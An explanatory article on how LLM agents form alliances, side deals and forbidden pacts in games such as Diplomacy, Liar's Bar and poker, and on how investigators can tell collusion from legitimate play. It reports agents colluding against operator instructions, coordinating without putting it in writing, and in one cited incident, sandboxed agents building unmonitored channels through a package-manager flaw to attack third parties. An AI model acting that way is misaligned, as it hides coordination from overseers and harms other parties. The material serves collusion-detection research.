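# Forbidden alliances and rule-breaking side deals among language-model agents in multiplayer strategy games

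## The games, the agents and the rules they can break

Large language models (LLMs) are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers set these models against one another in board games, card games, elimination contests and simulated markets to study how they negotiate, plan, cooperate and deceive. When a game has three or more players and lets them talk, the models form alliances. Many of these alliances are ordinary play, but others break a rule of the game, a rule of the contest it is part of, or an instruction from the person who deployed the model.

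Rule-breaking alliances are also a concern outside games. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) point to automated pricing and auctions as settings where self-interested agents could profit from coordinating in secret. Games let researchers study that behaviour with known incentives and complete records. They also reward a lot of scheming that the rules allow, so readers need to know a game's rules before they can judge a pact between two players.

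### How a language model plays a game

An LLM agent is a large language model that receives a game's state and rules as text and returns messages and moves. A program called a harness connects the model to the game and enforces the rules, according to the definition in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest set in Europe before the First World War. Each turn, the harness gives the agent a written description of who holds which territory, where the nearest enemy units are and which moves are legal. It also gives the agent its current goals, its private diary and its rating of every other player on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally". The agent then negotiates over several rounds (three in the standard benchmark) and can send each message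 to everyone or to selected players.

When negotiation ends, the agent writes itself a summary, because it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its moves. It is prompted to state which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. The agent then submits its orders in standard notation, such as "A Par-Pic" to send an army from Paris to Picardy. If a reply is malformed or illegal, the harness prompts the agent again, then defaults to leaving the unit where it is or sending no message.

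Because everything passes through the harness as text, researchers have a record that no human tournament director has. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) released the logs of 999 games, including private conversations, public speeches and the reason for each vote. The logs also include the model's reasoning when its developer exposes it.

The harness also determines which rules an agent can break. An illegal army move fails. Two agents cannot talk privately unless the software gives them a private channel, which lets some players exchange messages that the others cannot read. But software cannot easily stop two agents from reaching an understanding about how to use messages and moves that are each legal on their own.

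### The families of game

Diplomacy allows the freest negotiation of these games. Seven players each control one of the great powers of 1901, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All units have the same strength, so an attacker generally needs the support of other units, often another player's. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players talk before every turn, make alliances openly or secretly, and then write orders that everyone reveals simultaneously. Neither spoken nor written agreements are binding. The game's designer, Allan Calhamer, likewise wrote in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that players may say anything and that "nothing said is binding". In *AI Diplomacy*, a version for LLM agents that the media company Every streamed online, each power may send up to five messages per negotiation phase, in any mix of private and public.

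Elimination games are modeled on the television competition *Survivor*. Murphy's game starts with seven agents under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every agent picks another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the whole group and casts a secret vote, and the agent with the most votes leaves. The five eliminated agents then choose the winner from the last two, so an ally whom a finalist discarded gets a vote on whether that finalist wins. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by lechmazur, describes a similar contest with eight players. Agents rank the partners they would like for private talks, and each pair then has three short exchanges before the vote.

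In hidden-role games, the rules themselves create a secret alliance. In Werewolf, the usual example, a majority of "villagers" tries to work out through discussion which players are secretly "werewolves", and the werewolves are expected to lie to protect one another. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes the game as a test of whether a model can detect manipulation as a villager and practise it as a werewolf. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a report on a Werewolf tournament among seven LLMs, gives a similar reason for choosing the game, which requires players to form alliances, manipulate and resist manipulation.

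Bluffing card games allow less talk, but a pact can still be valuable. Zeng and Rudzicz used Liar's Bar, in which four players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and each failed challenge raises the loser's risk of elimination. Two players who share their hands and agree never to challenge each other can bluff safely, while the other two can still be challenged. Poker at a full table can offer similar opportunities, but the poker tournament that Kelly announced is heads-up, with two players per game, so there is no third player to collude against.

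Bargaining and market games centre on making deals. *So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964) gives the rules of a four-player game that depends almost entirely on persuasion. Each player starts with seven chips of one colour and adds chips to piles on the table. When two chips of the same colour are played in a row, the owner of that colour captures the pile, discards one chip and keeps the rest. A player who must move but has no chips is out unless another player gives them captured chips, and the last player remaining wins. Gifts are unconditional, so the giver has no guarantee of anything in return.

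Market games take place in a simulated economy instead of on a board. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, covers experiments in which agents set prices, choose how much to produce, or sell in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers. In some of the auctions, sellers can message one another. An alliance in these games usually means keeping prices high or dividing the market, at the buyers' expense.

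### Alliances, side deals, promises and betrayals

An alliance is two or more players coordinating their play for mutual benefit, whether or not the rules allow it. A side deal is an agreement between some of the players that the others are not part of. In Werewolf, the werewolves are allies from the start without any side deal, because the rules put them on the same team. Two Diplomacy players who privately agree to divide a third player's territory have made a side deal, and they become allies once they act on it.

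A promise is a commitment that one player makes to another about future play, and betrayal means acting against it. Both terms are less clear in practice. Duffy and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that labels transcripts, to find the promises in Diplomacy messages. They told the judge to count plain commitments ("I will...") and conditional ones, but also "Let's..." and "We should...", which a human player might take as suggestions. A second judge marked a promise as broken if the player attacked the other party, helped someone else to attack, or failed to provide promised support. The betrayal rate was the share of recorded promises that the player's later moves broke.

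None of these terms implies wrongdoing. A forbidden pact is an alliance or side deal that breaks a rule of play, an event rule or an operator's instruction, and whether a given pact falls under that heading depends on facts about the rules that the pact itself may not reveal. (The formal definitions of collusion that economists and computer scientists use instead look at who gains and who loses.)

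### Three sources of a prohibition

A rule of play defines the game itself by setting who may speak, when, and what moves exist. The twelfth rule of So Long Sucker is an unusually clear example. It permits coalitions of any form and sets no penalty for breaking them, but players may not confer away from the table during the game or make agreements before it starts. The rule limits when and where players can make deals but leaves the terms to them.

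An event rule is set by whoever runs the contest. The *Site Rules* of Backstabbr, a website for playing Diplomacy, allow players to lie to allies and break promises. They prohibit discussing a game outside its own message system to gain an advantage, and "metagaming", which means allying because of a relationship outside the game. The *Rulebook* of webDiplomacy, another Diplomacy site, also prohibits players in games with restricted messaging from using the "pause" button to signal to one another, for instance by voting for a pause to hint that they want a draw among fewer players.

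Both sites wrote their rules for people, but an organiser could apply the same idea to LLM entries by banning any entry from playing for another. The comparison is less clear for Backstabbr's ban on one person holding two positions in a game, because the standard benchmark of Duffy and colleagues fills all six opposing seats with copies of one model, Devstral-Small. Each copy has its own diary and goals, so the six are not quite a single player, but nobody has settled what "the same player" should mean for a language model.

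An operator's instruction is what the person deploying the agent told it to do or not to do, usually in its prompt. In *Institutional AI* (2026), LLM firms in a simulated market choose how much to produce. Their prompt forbids coordinating output with competitors, dividing up products between firms, holding back production to raise prices, and coordinating through "announcements or implicit signaling". Nothing but the prompt enforces these rules, and the same prompt tells each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, which gives it a motive to restrict output. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a simpler prompt that told pricing agents to avoid collusion without saying how, so it was unclear which prices would break the rule.

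The three sources can give opposite answers about one and the same agreement. Suppose that two players agree to turn on a third:

| Where and how they agree | Status | Source of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy under the published rules, in another room (Renegade Game Studios) | Allowed | None |
| So Long Sucker, aloud at the table (Hausner and colleagues) | Allowed | None |
| So Long Sucker, in another room (Hausner and colleagues) | Banned | Rule of play |
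| Online Diplomacy with public messages only, by email (webDiplomacy) | Banned | Event rule |
| Online Diplomacy, public game, between friends who joined together (webDiplomacy) | Banned | Event rule |
| Online Diplomacy, invitation-only game, between friends whose connection every player knows about (webDiplomacy) | Allowed, if the deal rests on the game alone | None |

The plan is the same in every row, and the resulting moves could be too, but the channel, the timing or the relationship behind the deal differs. An operator could also tell an agent to make no private agreements in a game whose rules allow them. The same deal would then be allowed for the agent's partner but forbidden for the agent.

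Some experiments do not fit neatly under any of the three. Zeng and Rudzicz offer agents a secret communication channel or a secret strategic hint, to share with one partner who must also consent. In the baseline version, the offer is made in the name of the game's designer, openly describes the advantage as unfair to the other players, and states no penalty for refusing. The unfairness is a reason to decline, but it does not obviously make accepting against the rules, especially when the offer is presented as the designer's own. Only one of the six wordings tested warns of consequences such as disqualification or lost points. Accepting under that wording comes much closer to breaking an event rule than under the others.

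### Betrayal that breaks no rule

Most benchmarks in which LLM agents form alliances allow players to make and break them, so much of the reported "betrayal" and "scheming" is legal play. Every's headline for the article on its Diplomacy games announced that the most successful models had learned to "lie, deceive, and betray". Duffy and colleagues present their promise tracking as a way to detect and measure deceptive behaviour. But the official Diplomacy rulebook treats such conduct as routine. Its example of how one stationary unit can block two others involves a Russian player who lied to Germany about moving an army out of Prussia.

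The same problem affects other games. The Elimination Game leaderboard includes a "buddy betrayal rate", which measures how often a model turns against a partner from its private chats, in a game that ends only when one player is left. In January 2026, four models played 162 games of *So Long Sucker* for a LessWrong post that presents the results as relevant to AI safety. But according to the post, a player must eventually betray an ally to win, so a model that never did so would be bad at the game.

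These measurements are still useful to anyone relying on an agent's commitments, because they indicate how well its promises predict its next move. They are weak evidence about whether the agent would break a rule, because it had no relevant rule to break. Murphy cautions that the stakes are low and that behaviour may change when they rise, which applies to all such games.

A betrayal rate can also make harmful behavior look good, because it counts broken promises, and a forbidden pact does its damage when the partners keep theirs. If two agents secretly agreed to fix a price, against their operators' instructions, and kept the agreement all game, their betrayal rate would be zero.

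## How to tell a forbidden pact from a legitimate alliance

A broken promise is weak evidence that a player broke a rule, but game organisers and researchers can identify a forbidden pact in other ways, mostly with four tests. An investigator can ask whether a rule bans the pact, whether the players used a channel that the game does not provide, whether the pact leaves someone worse off, and whether each player is still trying to win for itself. Each test needs different evidence, and each gives a wrong answer or no answer in some games.

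### The rule test

Under the rule test, an investigator checks whether a stated prohibition covers the pact, who issued the prohibition, and whether the agent knew about it. This requires the published rules, any rules for the event, the operator's prompt, and a record of the text the agent had received when it made the deal.

The tournament rules of Poker TDA (2026), a trade association of the poker tournament industry, make it each player's responsibility to "know and comply with the rules", so a human entrant can hardly claim not to have known them. An LLM agent, however, relies on what the harness sends it. If the harness leaves out an event rule, or drops it when summarising earlier turns, the agent can break that rule with nothing in its context to warn it. The organiser may still treat this as a breach, but it is poor evidence that the agent is willing to break rules. The model may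 also have learned the rule in training, but this cannot be determined from the log.

The rules don't cover every kind of conduct. *Meta-Gaming and Diplomacy*, an article from the Diplomacy hobby, describes a player who demanded a surety for good behaviour from his neighbours on the board. If a neighbour then offered more cash for a specific favour, the article would class that as bribery. Its author assumes that one defender of the practice saw no rule against it and concluded that players had to tolerate it. The defender has a point if the rules are the only test, at least until an organiser adds a rule against the practice.

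Other rules leave the decision to an official. Under the Poker TDA rules, fairness takes priority over technical rules in unusual circumstances, and the floor staff's decisions are final, so no one could work out every ruling in advance from the text. A prompt that tells an agent to "play fairly" is just as open to interpretation, and usually no official is present to interpret it.

A few definitions rely on disapproval instead of rules. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a page about research the foundation would like to fund, defines the term as "undesired cooperation". *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that no neutral definition is available. One reply gives the example of two friends improving a business plan together, which may hurt rival firms but isn't collusion because society regards it as fair competition. Such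 definitions depend on whose disapproval counts. In a game, that is normally the designer, organiser or operator, so whether a pact is collusion again depends on what they prohibited.

### The channel test

Bridge is the clearest precedent for a test based on communication channels, because its partners are allies by rule and only how they communicate is in question. *Law 73* (2024) of duplicate bridge, the tournament form of the game, limits communication between partners during the auction and play to their calls and plays, with specific exceptions. Players must not use emphasis, mannerism or deliberate hesitation to add information. A player who learns something from a partner's remark or pause must not take advantage of it. The same law lets players deceive their opponents through a call or play, provided that no concealed understanding between the partners protects the deception.

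The World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023) put Law 89 and the new *Law 73* into force on 1 January 2024. Law 89 makes even an attempt to pass information by prohibited means an offence, regardless of the result of the hand or what the partner did next. It also accepts two kinds of statistical evidence. A correlation between a player's manner and that player's own cards suggests that the player is sending signals. A correlation between a player's odd choices and cards that only the partner or an opponent can see suggests that the player is receiving them.

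A case before the Court of Arbitration for Sport shows how much data such an accusation can involve. The laws at the time called prearranged signalling "the gravest possible offense", and an analyst alleged that two players were passing information through the orientation of the card they led. He developed the hypothesis from 10 of the competition's 13 matches and concluded that it predicted the orientation on 82 of 85 leads. The fit is striking, but anyone who searches a long record for a code will eventually find some pattern. A fair test would fix the hypothesis first and then try it on new hands.

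Diplomacy without talking raises the same problem among rivals. webDiplomacy's pause-button ban applies when messages are restricted, but an organiser must also decide whether to allow signals in the moves themselves. Suppose Austria orders its army to support an Italian unit that nobody is threatening. The order is legal and has little military use, but Italy will probably read it as an offer of friendship. A strict ban on signalling would prohibit the order, while a rule that players may communicate only through their moves would allow it, which is roughly how bridge treats calls and plays.

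In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) use a working definition of collusion in which two or more agents communicate with one another and then all take a harmful action. They regard joint action without communication as mere coordination. They count messages passed through intermediaries as communication, as well as observing one another's past actions. This broad view of communication makes sense for agents that may be hiding a code. But in a board game with public moves, every player has watched every other player by the second turn, so the condition excludes almost nobody.

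The test works best where the channel is plainly illegitimate. Rose and colleagues cite a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents confined to isolated environments exploited a flaw in a package manager, a tool for installing software, to build message channels that nobody had intended or was monitoring. They used the channels to coordinate attacks on third parties. An investigator could tell that something was wrong without reading the messages.

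But a forbidden pact can also form in a permitted channel. If two poker players agree aloud, in front of the whole table, to check (decline to bet) for the rest of a hand, Poker TDA still lists that agreement as prohibited conduct. Secrecy doesn't distinguish forbidden pacts from legitimate alliances either. Diplomacy's rules allow secret alliances, although one reply to the LessWrong post insists that collusion means a secret agreement. The post's author notes that people called the agents' behavior in the OpenAI incident collusion even though the agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans.

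### The outcome test

Economists and computer scientists often look at results instead. In 2023, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues gave a general definition based on results in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. According to Rose and colleagues, Foxabbott's group started from three usual components of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. Foxabbott's group kept only the third, because the harm is the same whether or not the agreement is secret, and because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

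The setting is a partially observable stochastic game, in which players act repeatedly, each sees only part of the situation, and chance can affect what happens. A policy is a player's way of choosing actions from what it has seen, and a joint policy, written π, is a set of policies, one for each player. Uᵢ(π) is player i's expected return when everyone follows π. The return is the sum of the player's rewards over the game, usually with later rewards discounted, and the expectation averages over chance.

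A joint policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to a baseline π if it meets three conditions, which Zeng and Rudzicz set out as follows:

1. The colluders and the victims are separate groups, with at least two colluders and at least one victim.
2. Every colluder expects a higher return than before: Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for each colluder j.
3. Every victim expects a lower return than before: Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for each victim i.

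*Strong collusion* also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, so no player could do better by changing only its own policy. Zeng and Rudzicz test only the weak form in their secret-tool experiments, because LLM agents don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies and checking for an equilibrium would require a separate analysis.

An invented example shows what the definition covers. England, France and Germany are three of the seven powers in a Diplomacy game played under the published rules. A power's return is its probability of winning outright, and the probability that one of the other four powers wins is 0.55 throughout the example.

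| Power | No alliance | England and France ally against Germany | France plays for England |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| France | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Germany | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In the middle scenario, England and France agree privately to divide Germany's territory. The two colluders and one victim form separate groups, which satisfies the first condition. England gains 0.06 and France gains 0.05, which satisfies the second, and Germany loses 0.11, which satisfies the third. The alliance is therefore weakly collusive, but it is also ordinary Diplomacy. The test detects coordinated harm, which the rules of Diplomacy encourage.

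Adding the equilibrium condition does not help distinguish forbidden pacts from legitimate alliances. Suppose France could raise its chance from 0.20 to 0.24 by attacking England once Germany has collapsed. The alliance is then not an equilibrium, so it is not strong collusion. If England guarded its coast well enough to make that attack unprofitable, and no other player could gain by changing its policy in either scenario, the same alliance would qualify as strong collusion. The equilibrium condition tests whether a pact can survive the partners' temptation to break it, and the result does not depend on whether they were allowed to make it.

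The last column describes a breach under many event rules. France has entered the game to help England win, perhaps because one person controls both, and gives up its own chances. France's return in game score falls from 0.15 to 0.05, so the second condition fails and the outcome test, which flagged the legal alliance, does not classify this pair as weakly collusive. An investigator could correct this by counting the rewards of whoever is behind both powers, but the game record does not include those rewards.

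Whether an alliance is weakly collusive also depends on the baseline. If France would otherwise have allied with Germany and had a 0.21 chance of winning, switching to England lowers its return to 0.20. Its alliance with England is then no longer weakly collusive, although neither the terms nor the results have changed. Zeng and Rudzicz have a natural baseline because they can run the same game without the secret tool. Diplomacy does not really have one, because players negotiate and form alliances in every normal game.

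Returns are also averages, so a single game gives a poor estimate of them. To measure England's gain of 0.06 at two standard errors, a researcher would need roughly 330 games with the alliance and as many without it, and more for France's smaller gain. A researcher can run that many games with LLM agents, at some expense, but a referee judging a single match cannot.

Rose and colleagues object to the definition on other grounds. They doubt that language models have coherent utilities, and they point out that an agent can be a colluder at one stage and a victim at another. They also want to cover harm to outsiders, as in the Hugging Face incident, where no agent was left worse off. The objections about utilities and outsiders matter less in games, because games have scores and the victims are normally players. The objection about changing roles applies fully to Diplomacy, where partners change.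 Rose and colleagues instead classify each action as harmful or not from the standpoint of an external party, such as the platform's operator. This approach gives up on a neutral measure of harm, and in a game it amounts to asking what the organiser prohibits.

The LessWrong post raises the question of who counts as a victim. Suppose an untrusted AI agent tries to hack a data centre, a monitoring model reports it, and a human shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human have cooperated against the agent, so the agent could call them the colluders. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring how much a coalition reduces a group's performance on the objective its designer intended, but rivals in a competitive game share no such objective.

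Outcome measures are still useful once someone has established a breach. They indicate how much damage it did and to whom.

### The purpose test

France's sacrifice for England is what the purpose test is meant to catch. It asks whether a player is still trying to win for itself, or for the team to which the rules assign it. (Without the second half, every werewolf in Werewolf and every bridge partner would fail.)

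Poker has the most developed rules of this kind. Poker TDA states that "Poker is an individual game." Penalties for soft play, which means going easy on a particular opponent, can include loss of chips or disqualification. Chip dumping, or losing chips to another player on purpose, brings disqualification. A separate one-player-to-a-hand rule prohibits discussing strategy with another player or a spectator. These bans apply whether or not players use a private channel, and soft play doesn't require a spoken agreement.

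A favour to a rival can be hard to tell from a mistake. Suppose a poker player holds the "exclusive nuts", a hand that no opponent can beat or tie, and is last to act in the final betting round. Checking looks like a favour, because a bet cannot lose and might win more, but a tired player may have misread the cards. Poker TDA does not automatically treat the check as soft play and leaves the decision to the tournament director. LLM agents call for even more caution, because they can play badly enough to help rivals by accident. Comparing how the same agent plays the same position against other opponents would help distinguish a favour from a mistake.

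An agent's logged diary or reasoning may settle the question, for example if it contains "I will let England win". A plausible selfish reason for a move is weaker evidence that the alliance is legitimate, because what an agent writes about a move may not reflect what led to it.

In online Diplomacy, whether an alliance is legitimate depends on how it began. webDiplomacy bars players from joining a game with a "predetermined intent to ally with or attack certain players", including people they met in an earlier game. *The Ethics of Diplomacy Part 3* (2020), a blog post on the hobby's customs, explains that one game is rarely enough to show a prior arrangement, because players naturally trust someone who was loyal last time and distrust someone who betrayed them. A single alliance may reflect only events on the board, but if two players ally in most of their games, that suggests they arranged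 it in advance.

LLM agents can carry loyalties between games only if something else carries over, such as memory or a recognisable name, as it does in some experiments. Zeng and Rudzicz ran Liar's Bar in sequences of 50 games and introduced their secret tools at game 20, so a pair that accepted one could stay allied for the rest of the sequence. An event rule like webDiplomacy's would forbid carrying an alliance forward in this way, even without a secret tool, but the experiment had no such rule.

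Rewards from outside the game can change what a player is trying to do. *The Ethics of Diplomacy* (2020) discusses tournaments that combine individual and team competitions, which give clubmates at the same board a reason to help each other. Organisers have often banned such team play. A similar problem arises when one company's models fill several seats in an LLM contest, or when agents vote for finalists from their own provider.

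*Survivor* permits almost any alliance, but according to Cheat Sheet's *Survivor 15 Rules Contestants Must Follow*, a contestant cannot promise another any part of the $1 million prize. Upton (2010), in *Survivor Contestants Cannot Share Winnings*, describes a contractual ban on pacts in which one player deliberately loses and the winner shares the prize, with a $5 million penalty. Such a pact would give one player a financial reason to lose, whereas both partners in an ordinary alliance still want to win.

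Sharing a prize is not inherently unfair, though. Splash Sports' *Full and Partial Prize Split (additional rules)* (2024) lets the remaining entrants in a sports prediction contest divide the prize if the seventh round is over, no more than ten entrants remain and all of them agree, so none of them can lose out to a deal they did not accept. In a full split, each gets an equal share. Backstabbr similarly allows players who share a household or network into the same game only if every other player knows about the connection and agrees in advance. In both cases, the rules permit conduct that would otherwise look suspicious because the other participants have consented to it.

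The purpose test fails most clearly when a player can no longer win. A Diplomacy player with one surviving unit may have no realistic goal left except to choose who benefits from its defeat. Helping a neighbour who kept a promise means playing for someone else's benefit, but it may also follow through on a threat that was sensible to make earlier, since neighbours who expect this will treat the player better. Unless an event rule says otherwise, an investigator should not infer a prior pact from that choice.

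### Players who coordinate without an agreement

Sometimes players' moves look coordinated but no one can find a deal. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, distinguish explicit collusion from tacit collusion, in which parties match one another's moves without communicating directly. Players often match moves innocently. If Russia is close to winning at Diplomacy, Turkey and Germany may both attack it in the same turn because each would otherwise lose.

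The distinction is harder to draw in poker when one player has bet all their chips and two others remain in the hand. Both of the others benefit if the first is eliminated, which is more likely if they both stay in to the end. Each might check for that reason alone, without any agreement. Poker TDA prohibits "agreeing to soft play/checking down". If the players haven't agreed, the tournament director has to judge whether their checking is soft play or self-interest, and the cards may support either reading.

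One way to separate these cases is to ask whether each player would have made the same move without the other's cooperation. Turkey would probably have attacked Russia regardless. Rose and colleagues include a similar causal condition in their ideal definition, which requires that the agent would not have acted harmfully without the message. They drop it from the working version because investigators cannot always rerun events to check. With LLM agents in a game, researchers often can, by restoring the position before a turn, deleting the suspicious messages, and sampling the agents' moves many times.

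Reruns will not resolve every case, because two copies of one model tend to reason alike and may make matching moves from the same public position without exchanging messages. Bridge's second statistical test is more useful here. If an agent's choices track a partner's hidden cards, and those cards have not influenced any public move, similar reasoning cannot explain the match and information must have passed between them. An investigator has less evidence in Diplomacy, because the whole board is public and only intentions are hidden.

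A transcript with no explicit agreement does not prove that agents acted independently. In one environment that Rose and colleagues studied, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so an investigator who required a written agreement would have missed almost all of them.

A rule against agreements does not necessarily ban players from coordinating without one. If the evidence shows coordinated moves but no agreement, "tacit coordination" is a more accurate label than "forbidden pact". The organiser can then decide whether to ban the moves themselves, as poker does with soft play (deliberately going easy on another player).

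### An ordered checklist

None of the four tests is enough alone, and the order in which an investigator applies them affects the result. The following sequence combines the definitions and precedents above and is not an established standard.

1. Rule: Find the prohibition and quote it. Record whether it is a rule of play, an event rule or an operator's instruction, and which players it binds. If there is none, the pact is a legitimate alliance, however ruthless.
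2. Knowledge: Check that the rule was in the agent's context when it acted, in words that cover the conduct. If not, record a breach by the organiser's standard but draw no conclusion about the agent's willingness to break rules.
3. Agreement: Look for an offer and an acceptance in messages, private notes or a tool log, then for patterns that only shared information could explain. Note the channel, since some rules ban the channel and not the deal.
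4. Conduct: Compare the moves with the agreement and with how the same agents play without it. Include moves that sacrifice a player's own chances for a partner.
5. Effect: Estimate who gained and who lost against a stated baseline, over enough games to exclude luck.

Effect comes last because it doesn't determine whether an agent broke a rule. Bridge's Law 89 applies "irrespective of the actual outcome", and incompetence doesn't excuse an attempt to cheat. Agreement and conduct need separate entries because agents don't always act on their agreements. Nakamura and colleagues observed agents that planned to collude in text but often chose non-collusive actions, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". Those agents have already broken a rule that bans agreements, but they may not have broken one that covers only actions.

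In the invented Diplomacy game, the alliance against Germany passes the checklist at the first step, regardless of Germany's 0.11 loss. The game in which France plays for England is harder to judge. Suppose that an event rule bans playing for another entrant and that France's prompt contained it. If France's operator told it to help England, and England's agent knew nothing of the plan, then the two had no agreement and France alone broke the rule. England gained 0.18 from the breach without joining any pact, and a detector that looked only for pairs of players with rising returns would have missed both players.

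## Promises and betrayals in Diplomacy and other games that permit them

Diplomacy's rules let players break any promise. Published rates of broken promises range from below 1% to above two-thirds, and much of that spread comes from how each experiment defines a promise and a breach.

### Contracts and sanctions before language-model players

Researchers have studied Diplomacy-playing programs since the 1980s, often in "no-press" games, where players cannot exchange messages. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) described agents from the AI company DeepMind that could negotiate, but only through a fixed protocol, not in ordinary language. The agents agree to contracts that restrict the orders each side may give. A contract might forbid Red to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, or require it to move from Piedmont to Marseilles. Because the terms refer to specific orders,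 a program can check exactly whether a player has broken them.

The first of these agents, called Baseline Negotiators, had to honour their contracts, and they won more often than agents that could not negotiate. Other agents could break contracts. Simple Deviators ignored what they had agreed, while Conditional Deviators chose their best orders assuming their partners would keep to the deal. Both beat the Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators did so overwhelmingly.

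DeepMind tried two defences against broken contracts. Binary Negotiators stopped communicating with any player that had broken a contract with them, while Sanctioning Agents changed their own goals to damage the offender's position. Both reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and sanctions reduced it more. When the researchers let a Learned Deviator adapt to Sanctioning Agents over many games, it broke contracts only when the immediate gain was large and the partner could do little to retaliate, usually late in the game. It kept more than 99.7% of its contracts and still had a slight advantage.

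An agent built to betray whenever it would benefit can therefore have a betrayal rate below 0.3%. A low rate may only mean that the agent seldom had a chance to gain from betrayal.

In the same year, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy while negotiating in ordinary language. According to Duffy and colleagues, it combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with planning algorithms and needed extensive training on human games. They also cite a later analysis that credited its success mainly to strategy rather than communication. Once agents negotiate in free text, a program can no longer check every promise against the orders. A promise such as "I'll look after your southern border" does not name a move, so somebody has to interpret it.

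### How the Diplomacy benchmark counts a broken promise

Duffy and colleagues gave that job to two instances of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They tracked four models (Qwen3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small), each playing France in eight games. The count works as follows:

1. A promise judge reads France's messages from one negotiation phase and marks those that contain a commitment. It sorts each promise into defence (non-aggression or protection), offence (a joint attack), neutrality (staying out of a conflict) or support (helping another player's unit), and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
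2. If there are several candidate promises, only the one with the highest confidence counts.
3. An orders judge compares that promise with the orders France gives in the same phase and marks it as kept or broken. It also labels the circumstances of a breach, for example as opportunistic or under pressure.

Step 2 discards information. Suppose France writes to England, "I'll support you into Belgium and keep my fleet out of the Channel," then gives the support but also sails into the Channel. Whether the tracker records a betrayal depends on which half of the sentence the promise judge assigned higher confidence.

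Mean betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The table shows what share of each type of promise each model broke and, in brackets, what share of the model's promises were of that type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
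| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |

All four models broke most of their offence and support promises and kept most of their other promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had an emergent sense of strategic disadvantage, making promises that were easy to keep and breaking those that would most limit their freedom.

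A model's overall rate of broken promises also depends on which kinds of promises it makes. Mistral-Small's broken support promises account for about 27 percentage points of the 46% overall rate that its row implies. The mix of promises explains less of the gap between Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. With Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix, Kimi-K2's rate would have fallen only from 51% to 48%. Most of the difference comes from defence and neutrality promises, which Kimi-K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash did. These comparisons are rough because each model played only eight games, and Duffy and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

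### Treachery or a bad order

An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct order. The benchmark makes such orders harder to write because its prompt lists each unit's legal moves and the ways it can support the agent's own units, but not the ways it can support another power's units. The agent has to work those out itself.

Duffy and colleagues report that models seldom used support moves and often got them wrong. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of all orders. If an agent tries to keep a promise of support but twice writes an illegal order, its unit does nothing, and the judge reviewing its orders may count that as a broken promise.

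An agent can also look loyal because it plays badly. Many models, especially smaller ones, ordered their units to hold position more than half the time, and a unit that never moves cannot break a non-aggression pact. The prompt discourages agents from keeping such promises, since it tells them all to "Expand aggressively" and to avoid passive holds. The difference between neutrality and support in the table may therefore partly reflect how hard each kind of promise is to keep. Broken defence promises are better evidence of treachery, because an attack normally requires a deliberate and legal order.

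The published betrayal rates do not separate deliberate betrayals from mistakes. Researchers could do so by reading the summary that each agent writes after negotiating. A breach was planned if the agent wrote that it would not honour the promise, and was a mistake if the agent meant to honour it but then wrote an illegal order.

The tracker can also miss a clear betrayal. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and sent Italy an ultimatum in autumn 1906. If Italy pulled back two armies, France would move an army to Tuscany and leave Italy in peace. Italy complied. In spring 1908, France invaded, and wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy". But the orders judge compares a promise only with orders from the same phase, so the invasion would not have raised France's betrayal rate unless France had repeated its promise in 1908. The method therefore works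 better for promises about the next move than for lasting alliances.

### How an imperfect judge shifts the rate

To check the judging, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The three runs had 84% raw agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

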